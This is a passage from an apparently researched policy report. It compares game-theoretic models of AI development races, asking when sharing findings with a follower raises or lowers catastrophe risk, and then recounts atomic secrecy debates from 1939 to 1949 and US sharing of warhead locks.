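Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team might run dangerous tests. In their model this raises the overall risk, because each team's precautions slow it down while its rival shares the benefit. When enmity is below 1, weaker teams become more careful, since their precautions now matter even if they lose, but this doesn't make up for the precautions that other teams drop. If both teams contribute equally to safety, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability,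 each team may take as little as half the precautions it otherwise would. The risk from losing teams matters for followers that release open weights, since other people can do harm with a model that never leads. It also gives weight to uplift for distant followers, which the 2013 formula leaves out.

### What publication reveals about the lead

Rivals can use a published result to catch up and to judge how far its author has got. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows every team's capability. All the risks in the table are for an enmity of 1.

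| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the column for two teams and µ = 2, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it is completely safe and cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now has an extra one-point chance of disaster, which is a loss of half a point overall. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams stay completely safe.

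A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, because a strong team expects to win and can be more careful. The stronger of the two teams wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk averages 1/3. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them instead. The gap is below 1 in three races out of four, and the risk in those races averages about 56%, which makes the overall risk about 42%. Two strong teams that are level would both be careful if they didn't know it, but they become dangerous when they find out. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is high-risk only if both teams are weak, which happens less often than two teams being close.

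The last column also shows that more competitors make things worse, at least at these values. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of disaster rises. So a spillover that brings a new competitor into the race can do harm even if the lead at the top stays the same for a while.

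The danger of revealing capabilities is less robust, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it depends on decisiveness (m). Rivals who learn that they are close may cut their safety, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. In one of their examples, with µ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a score advantage of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and an advantage of 0.5 wins 95%, so openness about capabilities is more dangerous only when the race is quite predictable.

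They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and in 1961 learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented this part of the race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 instead intensified the race by showing American leaders that they had underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme, which succeeded four months later.

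The missile case fits the model only up to 1961. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so learning that it was well ahead evidently did not persuade it to slow down. This is also a problem for the 2013 model, in which a leader with a large and publicly known lead should use that lead to take more precautions.

In both models, each team also chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two profit-seeking firms speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the more advanced firm's capability gets further ahead of safety research. At moderate levels of risk, two equally advanced firms can hold each other to a safe pace, because each knows that if it exceeds that pace, the other will start racing. This works only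 if each firm detects the other's cheating soon enough. When firms keep new systems hidden for a long time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and the restraint breaks down.

Keeping a system's capabilities secret can therefore be harmful, even where it is sensible to keep secret how to build it. A developer can publish the system's test scores, so that rivals know roughly where they stand, without revealing how it was built.

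## Race models in which a stronger follower can lower the risk

In the 2013 race model, the leader drops all its precautions once a follower draws level, and no team has the option of waiting until it understands the technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe gave two rival states that option and found that a follower can become less dangerous when it catches up. The paper is still a preliminary draft, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has published a summary of the main results.

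### Waiting or deploying too early

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. A state below level 3 can wait or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Stronger versions are more likely to win but, at a given level of knowledge, more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues.

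Enmity, e, works as it does in the 2013 model. Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for a disaster. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

These figures come from solving the model with values close to one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which knowledge grows slowly (a 1% chance per period). A follower at level 1 that tries its only version wins 3% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time. A state at level 2 can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which wins 13% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time. Its strongest version wins 14% of the time but causes a disaster 11% of the time, so the state has little reason to use it. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster. The follower in the top row is so far behind that its attempts would succeed only 1% of the time.

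| Follower's position | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 8% (follower waits) | 8% (follower waits) |
| Somewhat behind | 7% (follower waits) | 41% (follower deploys) |
| Level with the leader | 7% (both deploy the safer version) | 7% (both deploy the safer version) |

The 41% comes from a follower that is desperate but still has some chance of winning. The leader is already deploying its safer version, so a follower that waits will almost certainly lose. When enmity is 0.9, the follower's expected loss is 0.88 if it waits and 0.84 if it gambles, so it gambles. When enmity is 0.5, losing isn't bad enough to justify the gamble. A follower that is far behind doesn't gamble either, because it would cause disasters and hardly ever win. Once the follower draws level, it can deploy a version that rarely causes a disaster and still win about as often as the leader.

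Uplift to a hostile follower can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far behind the follower is. Moving it from far behind to somewhat behind raises the risk from 8% to 41%, and moving it from somewhat behind to level lowers the risk to 7%. A single paper would rarely move a follower from far behind to level. Stafford and colleagues think that a follower may grow more cautious as the gap shrinks, but the model has only three levels of knowledge, which is too few to determine how much of the gap has to close.

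When enmity is low, the risk rises if the follower catches up. At an enmity of 0.15, the leader prefers to wait until it has mastered the technology, and the risk is about 3%. If the follower draws level, each state fears that the other will deploy first, so both deploy the safer version early and the risk rises to about 7%.

These results also hold in versions where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or where more than two states compete. With three states, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie when enmity is in a middle range. But where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues always use the safest, so real rivals might do worse. They also warn against using the model to justify helping one side. Helping the leader pull further away could also make the follower give up, and reducing enmity may work better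 than helping either side.

### Safer technology, riskier deployment

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which is called *risk compensation*. In this model, this response can make a safety finding harmful even if the finding gives nobody new capability.

In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the strongest version each state can build causes a disaster in 25% of attempts, both states wait. If the follower then catches up, both use the weaker version, which causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. The total risk in the model is about 4%. If safety research cuts the 25% to 15%, both states deploy their strongest version immediately, and the total risk rises to about 16%. Even if the research made the strongest version as safe as the weaker one, the total would still be about 5%, because the states would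 no longer wait for knowledge that removes the danger altogether.

More hostile rivals may already be deploying their strongest versions, in which case safety research can only help. Sharing safety findings is therefore more likely to reduce risk when enmity is high, a surprising result for anyone who wants to keep them from enemies. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting to share safety results until they greatly reduce the danger, or working on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose it instead.

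Risk compensation weakens the earlier argument that publishing a safety finding helps when a less careful follower adopts it. That argument assumed the follower would keep deploying the same kind of system, but AI developers may well deploy stronger models instead, since many of their safety frameworks allow this once the safeguards are good enough.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader could also offer uplift in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied such a bargain in a companion draft, *The IAEA Solution*. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the follower stops pursuing one dangerous kind of technology. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

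Money is harder to use as an incentive not to race. Suppose the leader pays the follower every year. The leader keeps advancing, and eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten anyone, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Paying everything at once also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. The follower also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, and neither side wastes effort duplicating the other's discoveries.

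If small, near-term advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the follower to stay out when the follower is far enough behind. If they bring more benefit and being first to very powerful AI is also worth a lot, the follower has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. According to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards are high the gap between them must be neither too large nor too small for a deal. A leader that is very far ahead expects to win without sharing anything, and a follower that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to settle for a share.

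The bargain can work even if monitoring is imperfect, because a leader that hid its discoveries would probably have to keep them out of its products, which would be expensive. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could cover all research up to a certain date, or name particular milestones and a schedule for sharing them.

The benefit comes from the restraint a follower accepts in exchange for a discovery, so the bargain is a poor argument for open publication. A follower who can already read the discovery has no reason to accept restraint for it. Publication could still help indirectly if it kept a follower close enough to the leader to be worth bargaining with, but it could just as easily bring the follower too close.

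### When a leader is willing to slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace. If one firm is behind, the cooperative outcome is that it races until it draws level, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up. Only the more advanced firm's progress affects the danger, so the follower doesn't add to it while catching up.

A smaller gap makes the leader more willing to slow down, because it has less lead to lose. In one example, safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm. Solving this example for a leader whose capability is level with safety research shows that it slows down immediately if its lead is below about 0.3 units of capability, and otherwise keeps racing for at least a while. Uplift to the follower can therefore lower the risk if it brings the lead below that point.

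A stronger follower can lower the risk only at intermediate levels of danger. When the danger is low, both firms race however large the gap between them, and a stronger follower makes no difference unless it passes the leader. When the danger is high enough, the leader slows down even with a large lead. But if safety research is already too far behind, the leader may prefer to keep racing forever.

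Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain. If firms doing safety research advance at half the speed of racing firms, a firm that cheats by racing in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms could shorten or end the secrecy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would both stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The states weigh the harm from losing control, C, relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

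The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and capability mostly decides who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 73% of the time with an advantage of 0.1 and 95% of the time with an advantage of 0.3.

| Leader's advantage | Risk of losing control if C = 1 | Risk of losing control if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% (only the follower races) | 3% (only the follower races) |
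| 0.2 | 15% (both race) | 6% (only the follower races) |
| 0.1 | 15% (both race) | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
| 0 | 15% (both race) | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |

When C is 1, a leader with a large advantage pauses because it will probably win anyway, and uplift to the follower takes away that security. When C is 3, uplift first makes the follower's gamble more likely to succeed. But once the follower is close enough, it has a reasonable chance of winning safely and becomes willing to pause if the leader does. Both states must also trust each other, because either will race if it expects the other to.

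The all-or-nothing choice probably exaggerates these jumps, since real governments could slow down without stopping. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

### Racing despite a shared disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a more pessimistic result, in which the size of the disaster doesn't deter anyone. Two players can each pay a cost, I, to deploy very powerful AI. The first to deploy wins a prize, V, if the system is safe, which happens with probability π. Otherwise both players lose D. A player's expected loss from disaster is the same whether it deploys or lets its rival deploy, so the player deploys as soon as πV exceeds I.

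As an invented example, suppose I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20. The expected loss from disaster is then 4, so deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 6.25. But either player will deploy for a prize of 1.25 to stop the other from deploying first. If D doubled, the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile would rise to 11.25, while the prize that triggers deployment would stay at 1.25.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If both could wait until the technology was safer, the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms are more willing to slow down when the danger is greater. Tan defends the assumption by describing a race that has already started, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

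The same paper shows how beliefs about caution can make a race worse. If a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 75%, the prize needed to trigger deployment falls to zero, and the player would deploy just to prevent the rival from doing so. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and cites public statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI leaders as examples. Developers convinced that their rivals are careless may therefore race harder, even if they are wrong. A safety finding that visibly made the follower more careful could weaken this motive.

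Uplift that makes a weak follower capable of deployment is harmful here. As long as the leader can verify that no rival is close, it can decide on the merits whether to deploy. Late in the race, though, a follower that learns through verification that the leader is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure on both sides. With the numbers above, promising the loser about 44% of the prize would make each player wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined.

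### Why competing laboratories go so fast

Open sharing looks best in the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

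Gan attributes the difference to two causes. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4%. The share due to competition depends on which cause is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the average falls to 44%.

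These percentages aren't evidence about real laboratories. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories in the model would choose the assumed speed, which means that strength has to account for whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain about the speed.

If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In this extreme case, helping followers is part of what makes everyone safer. But in practice, laboratories release findings late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. A laboratory that publishes one paper and keeps the rest of its work secret leaves most of the competition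 in place.

In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises with the number of laboratories, so uplift that creates a new competitor is harmful. Total risk also rises with the number of laboratories in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Neither result means that helping an existing competitor has the same effect as adding a new one.

### Which conditions can anyone observe?

The table gives the conditions under which each model makes a follower's uplift harmful, neutral or beneficial.

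| Model | Harmful | No effect | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | A distant, hostile follower becomes able to gamble, or a less hostile one draws level | Enmity is so low that nobody deploys early | A capable, very hostile follower draws level |
| Stafford and Trager | The gap becomes too small for a bargain | A bargain remains possible, or impossible, either way | The follower gives up dangerous work in return, or the gap becomes small enough for a bargain |
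| Fudenberg and Koh | The follower passes a leader that is already ahead of safety research | Both firms race anyway and the follower stays behind | A smaller lead persuades the leader to slow down |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader loses the security that let it pause | Both states make the same choices as before and neither pauses alone | Both states become willing to pause and trust each other |
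| Tan | A follower becomes able to deploy | Both players can already deploy | The leader comes to see the follower as safer |
| Gan | A new laboratory joins the race | None worked out | Every laboratory shares everything at once |

Outsiders can at least roughly count the competitors and measure the lead in months. Embedded evaluators could find out how long companies keep strong systems hidden. The perceived harm of losing control is harder to measure. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. This evidence shows concern, but not how much risk a government would accept to avoid losing a race.

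Enmity is even harder to measure, because rivals have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they would gamble. It can also determine whether helping the follower raises or lowers the risk. In the worked example from Stafford and colleagues, the follower starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.79. Helping it draw level slightly raises the risk when enmity is 0.75 but cuts it by about 34 percentage points when enmity is 0.85, and nobody can measure the hostility between two governments precisely enough to distinguish those two values.

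A follower that already releases systems its own engineers consider poorly tested may be gambling because it is behind, in which case catching up might make it more careful. But it may simply be careless, in which case uplift would give a careless developer stronger systems.

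## Fission papers and atomic secrecy, 1939 to 1949

Rivals' intentions are rarely as clear as Germany's were in the spring of 1939. Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, and in March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few physicists tried to keep further results from Germany while still sharing them with friendly laboratories. In this report's terms, they gave a very high weight to spillovers that would help Germany and almost none to those that would help France or Britain.

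### Szilard, Joliot and the neutron papers

A bomb or a reactor needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split at least one more. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was working at Columbia University, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939. He warned that if fission released neutrons, it might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments".

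In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By mid-March both the Paris and Columbia groups had found the neutrons. Joliot's team published in *Nature*. The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to delay them. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but would not print the papers until the danger had passed. Manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed. Joliot replied in early April that he would publish.

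Szilard thought it prudent to assume that a chain reaction would work, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought it more prudent to play down the possibility, which he considered unlikely. Fermi also considered publication basic to scientific morality, though he agreed to go along with a majority. Niels Bohr cooperated but doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

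The French also had more practical reasons. They expected nuclear power to arrive long before nuclear weapons, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A mistaken press report had persuaded them that Americans had already published the main result. In a letter that April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but insisted that it cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. Taken literally, this condition included the German laboratories, so no agreement could have satisfied both him and Szilard.

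On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks, German physicists had alerted their education ministry and War Office, and official research began. The same paper also led George Thomson to warn the British government and start experiments of his own. Thomson later chaired the committee whose 1941 report helped persuade the United States to build a bomb. Weart calls the collapse of Szilard's plan disastrous. But although nobody could have known it in April 1939, the paper's help to Britain probably mattered more than its help to Germany, which never built a working reactor.

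### American self-censorship in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard held back a paper, finished in February 1940, that showed how a reactor might work. He also asked the government's uranium committee to compensate young physicists, whose careers would suffer if they didn't publish. The committee did almost nothing. At one of its rare meetings, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

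In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* published a report by two Berkeley physicists of an experiment that demonstrated the first step of Turner's process. The two had not noticed its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

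Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee read all papers on fission before publication. The committee would release harmless papers, circulate sensitive ones to a limited group, and eventually publish those with their original dates. With France collapsing, most leading physicists agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. According to Inference (2021), a Berkeley group discovered plutonium that December and submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

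Rivals could still work out some of what the Americans withheld. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told his army in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, about two months after Turner had the idea. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

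### Did a withheld measurement mislead the German project?

The greatest success claimed for this censorship concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns (the lower the figure, the better the moderator). Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this number secret, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to.

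In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured graphite's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction became impossible at 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, also links the end of German work on graphite moderators to Bothe's result. Weart suggests only that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

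Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite really was poor, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The last column of the table expresses all impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons.

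| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (boron equivalent, parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, used by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, from a purer raw material | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first American reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Bothe was therefore roughly right about the graphite that Germany could make, though wrong about carbon itself. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi found that much of the boron in his own sample had apparently disappeared, and he couldn't explain it either. The American reactor worked in December 1942 largely because a Pennsylvania company had found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, and because the government gave the work its highest priority. Siemens had lost its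 supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and Germany was short of coke even for steel.

Fermi's figure of 3.0 could still have helped Bothe. It matched Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, so it would have suggested that something other than carbon was absorbing the neutrons. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. On this evidence, the secret figure would not have given German scientists better coke and could have saved them a few months at most.

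Park and colleagues' case has a weak point, because in 1947 a Siemens manager claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. A government that was sure graphite would work might have looked harder for more. But by early 1942 the German army wanted only projects that would produce results soon, and it handed the research to a civilian ministry, so the withheld measurement probably made little difference in Germany. It may have mattered more in Britain, where physicists also thought carbon an unlikely moderator. Keeping the figure from an enemy may therefore have set back a friendly country.

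### Bohr, Stimson and the Soviet Union

As Germany neared defeat, the dispute turned to whether to share atomic information with the Soviet Union. Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to consult the Soviet government before the bomb was ready. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he believed that everything that might threaten the world's security should be open to the world. He knew such openness would be out of character for the Soviet government and saw this as a reason to approach it early. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he warned that nuclear weapons would transform international competition.

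That September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), kept the project secret from the rest of the world and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. It also promised that full American collaboration with Britain would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it.

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, doubted that international control of atomic energy could work if it depended on an autocratic state, according to OSTI, an American government science office. By September he thought that demanding political reform from the Soviet Union in return for cooperation would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed a direct offer to Moscow. The United States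 would stop developing and making bombs, and put its existing ones out of use, if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to matching limits. The three countries might also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy.

Stimson admitted that this might give the Soviet Union a bomb slightly sooner. He estimated that it would otherwise need between four and twenty years, but he thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the country would be cooperative by then. In terms of the race models, he accepted a smaller lead in exchange for less enmity. His evidence was thin, since he relied mainly on a general belief that trusting people makes them trustworthy. Stalin's government might have taken the offer and kept building in secret. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported the proposal, but the cabinet was divided and Truman took the issue to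 the United Nations instead. Stimson had warned against this because he expected the Soviet government to take a direct American offer more seriously.

### The Smyth Report

By then the United States had already made a good deal public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In an account for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, Smyth recalled that Truman made the final decision to release it on the advice of Stimson, General Leslie Groves and others. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the report as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy, since scientists wanted citizens to understand the new weapon and the army wanted to mark the limit of what anyone from the project could say.

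Groves, who had run the project, protected technical details but let Smyth explain which methods of producing bomb material had worked. He thought newspapers would reveal this anyway. Critics replied that the general picture was the more valuable secret, because anyone who pursued the right methods would discover the details. This objection seems strong, since a country that knows which methods work can avoid spending years on the others.

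Soviet editors quickly translated the Smyth report. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found that the Russian version contained, word for word, a sentence that American officials had cut from their second edition. The sentence revealed that fission waste products had nearly stopped the reactors that made plutonium. American physicists also used the report. Physics Today quotes the preface of a 1946 fission textbook, whose writers insisted that any physicist, Russian or American, could have worked out its contents from the Smyth report and the recent literature.

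### International control and the Atomic Energy Act

In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed a different way to divide up nuclear technology. An international authority would own uranium mines and the plants that produced bomb material, while individual countries could do safer work, such as making isotopes for medicine. If a country seized a dangerous plant, the others would know at once and have time to respond. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages as the authority took control. The plan assigned activities according to how dangerous they were, so countries would not have to judge one another's character.

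Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto penalties for violators. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, because otherwise it would have had to open itself to inspection while only the Americans had bombs. The United States feared giving up its lead before controls existed. The two sides never agreed on the order of the steps, and the plan failed.

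Congress had meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a category of "restricted data" for almost all information about making nuclear weapons, producing their material or using that material for power. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it, even if a scientist had discovered it without government help. Physics World reports that the Commission later quietly extended the category to information that might damage its own position, including details of experiments in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge.

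The Act also ended most of the cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Churchill, and treated Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, much like any other foreign country. Many members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress learned of the wartime agreement with Britain only in 1947. In January of that year Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Cutting Britain off therefore delayed its bomb but did not prevent it, and probably made both countries pay for some of the same research.

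### How long secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, thirteen days sooner than Stimson's shortest estimate. Groves had said it might take up to twenty years. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely.

Spies account for part of the difference. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet engineers largely copied it for their first test. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, the spies saved it two or three years at most. The effect of the Smyth Report is harder to assess because the spies had already supplied much of what it revealed.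 It probably helped most by giving ordinary Soviet scientists and engineers, who could not see intelligence files, a reliable outline of the whole problem.

Neither source could supply uranium. The Soviet Union had little when the war ended, and the more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds that its troops found in Germany may have saved it about a year. Soviet scientists also had to build reactors, extract plutonium and check the stolen information, which could have been wrong or planted. Their first reactor ran in December 1946. They also worked on a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which they tested in 1951. The Soviet shortage of uranium, like the German shortage of pure coke, made knowledge less useful to its recipient, however hostile that recipient was.

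### Trust in states and evidence of caution

In all these disputes, people weighted recipients by how far they trusted a government with a weapon. Szilard feared what Hitler would do with a bomb, and Congress wanted to preserve an American monopoly. Neither asked which country's laboratories gave up the most speed to avoid accidents. The American record alone would not have shown that America was the more cautious, since two Los Alamos physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. The Soviet record was worse. From 1949 a Soviet plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers used for drinking water. Trust in a government's intentions was a reasonable basis for weighting when the main danger was deliberate use of a weapon, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about caution when the main danger is an accident.

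Trust in a state was also a poor guide to whether secrets would be safe there. Fuchs came to Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, so part of what the Soviets gained came through Britain, the ally Roosevelt had chosen to trust. Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos, was American.

Szilard had better conditions for secrecy than anyone after him. In early 1939 only two groups were running the crucial neutron experiment, and in 1940 very few people knew Fermi's figure for carbon. Bothe's mistake about carbon also misled the Germans for a while. Yet the best estimate is that the graphite secret gained a few months, because Hanle found the boron in the graphite. By late 1945 thousands of people knew parts of the design, and the bombing of Hiroshima had shown every government that a bomb would work.

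## Sharing nuclear safety devices and civilian technology with rivals

Once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, the United States had a reason to help secure them. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders, or a thief who got hold of a warhead, could start a war that neither government wanted. American officials therefore had to decide whether to share safety knowledge with a rival they distrusted.

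### Locks on warheads

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Senior commanders keep the code from the people who hold the weapon. The first locks were fairly simple additions to existing weapons. Engineers built later ones deep inside the warhead, so that an intruder could not bypass them without disabling the weapon.

The United States first wanted these locks because of its allies. By 1960 it had stationed warheads across Europe, some on aircraft that allied pilots flew. President Kennedy's June 1962 order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, required locks on all the weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

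That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He explained what they did and why the United States wanted them, but not how to build one. The administration hoped the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. It was still deciding how widely to use the locks on its own weapons. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready.

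It is unclear how much the speech helped. The Soviet Union later had coded locks of its own, but its leaders already kept tight control of warheads, and its engineers could have thought of the locks without American help. The disclosure did the United States very little harm, because knowing that a warhead can have a lock doesn't help anyone build a better warhead.

### When the United States helped and when it refused

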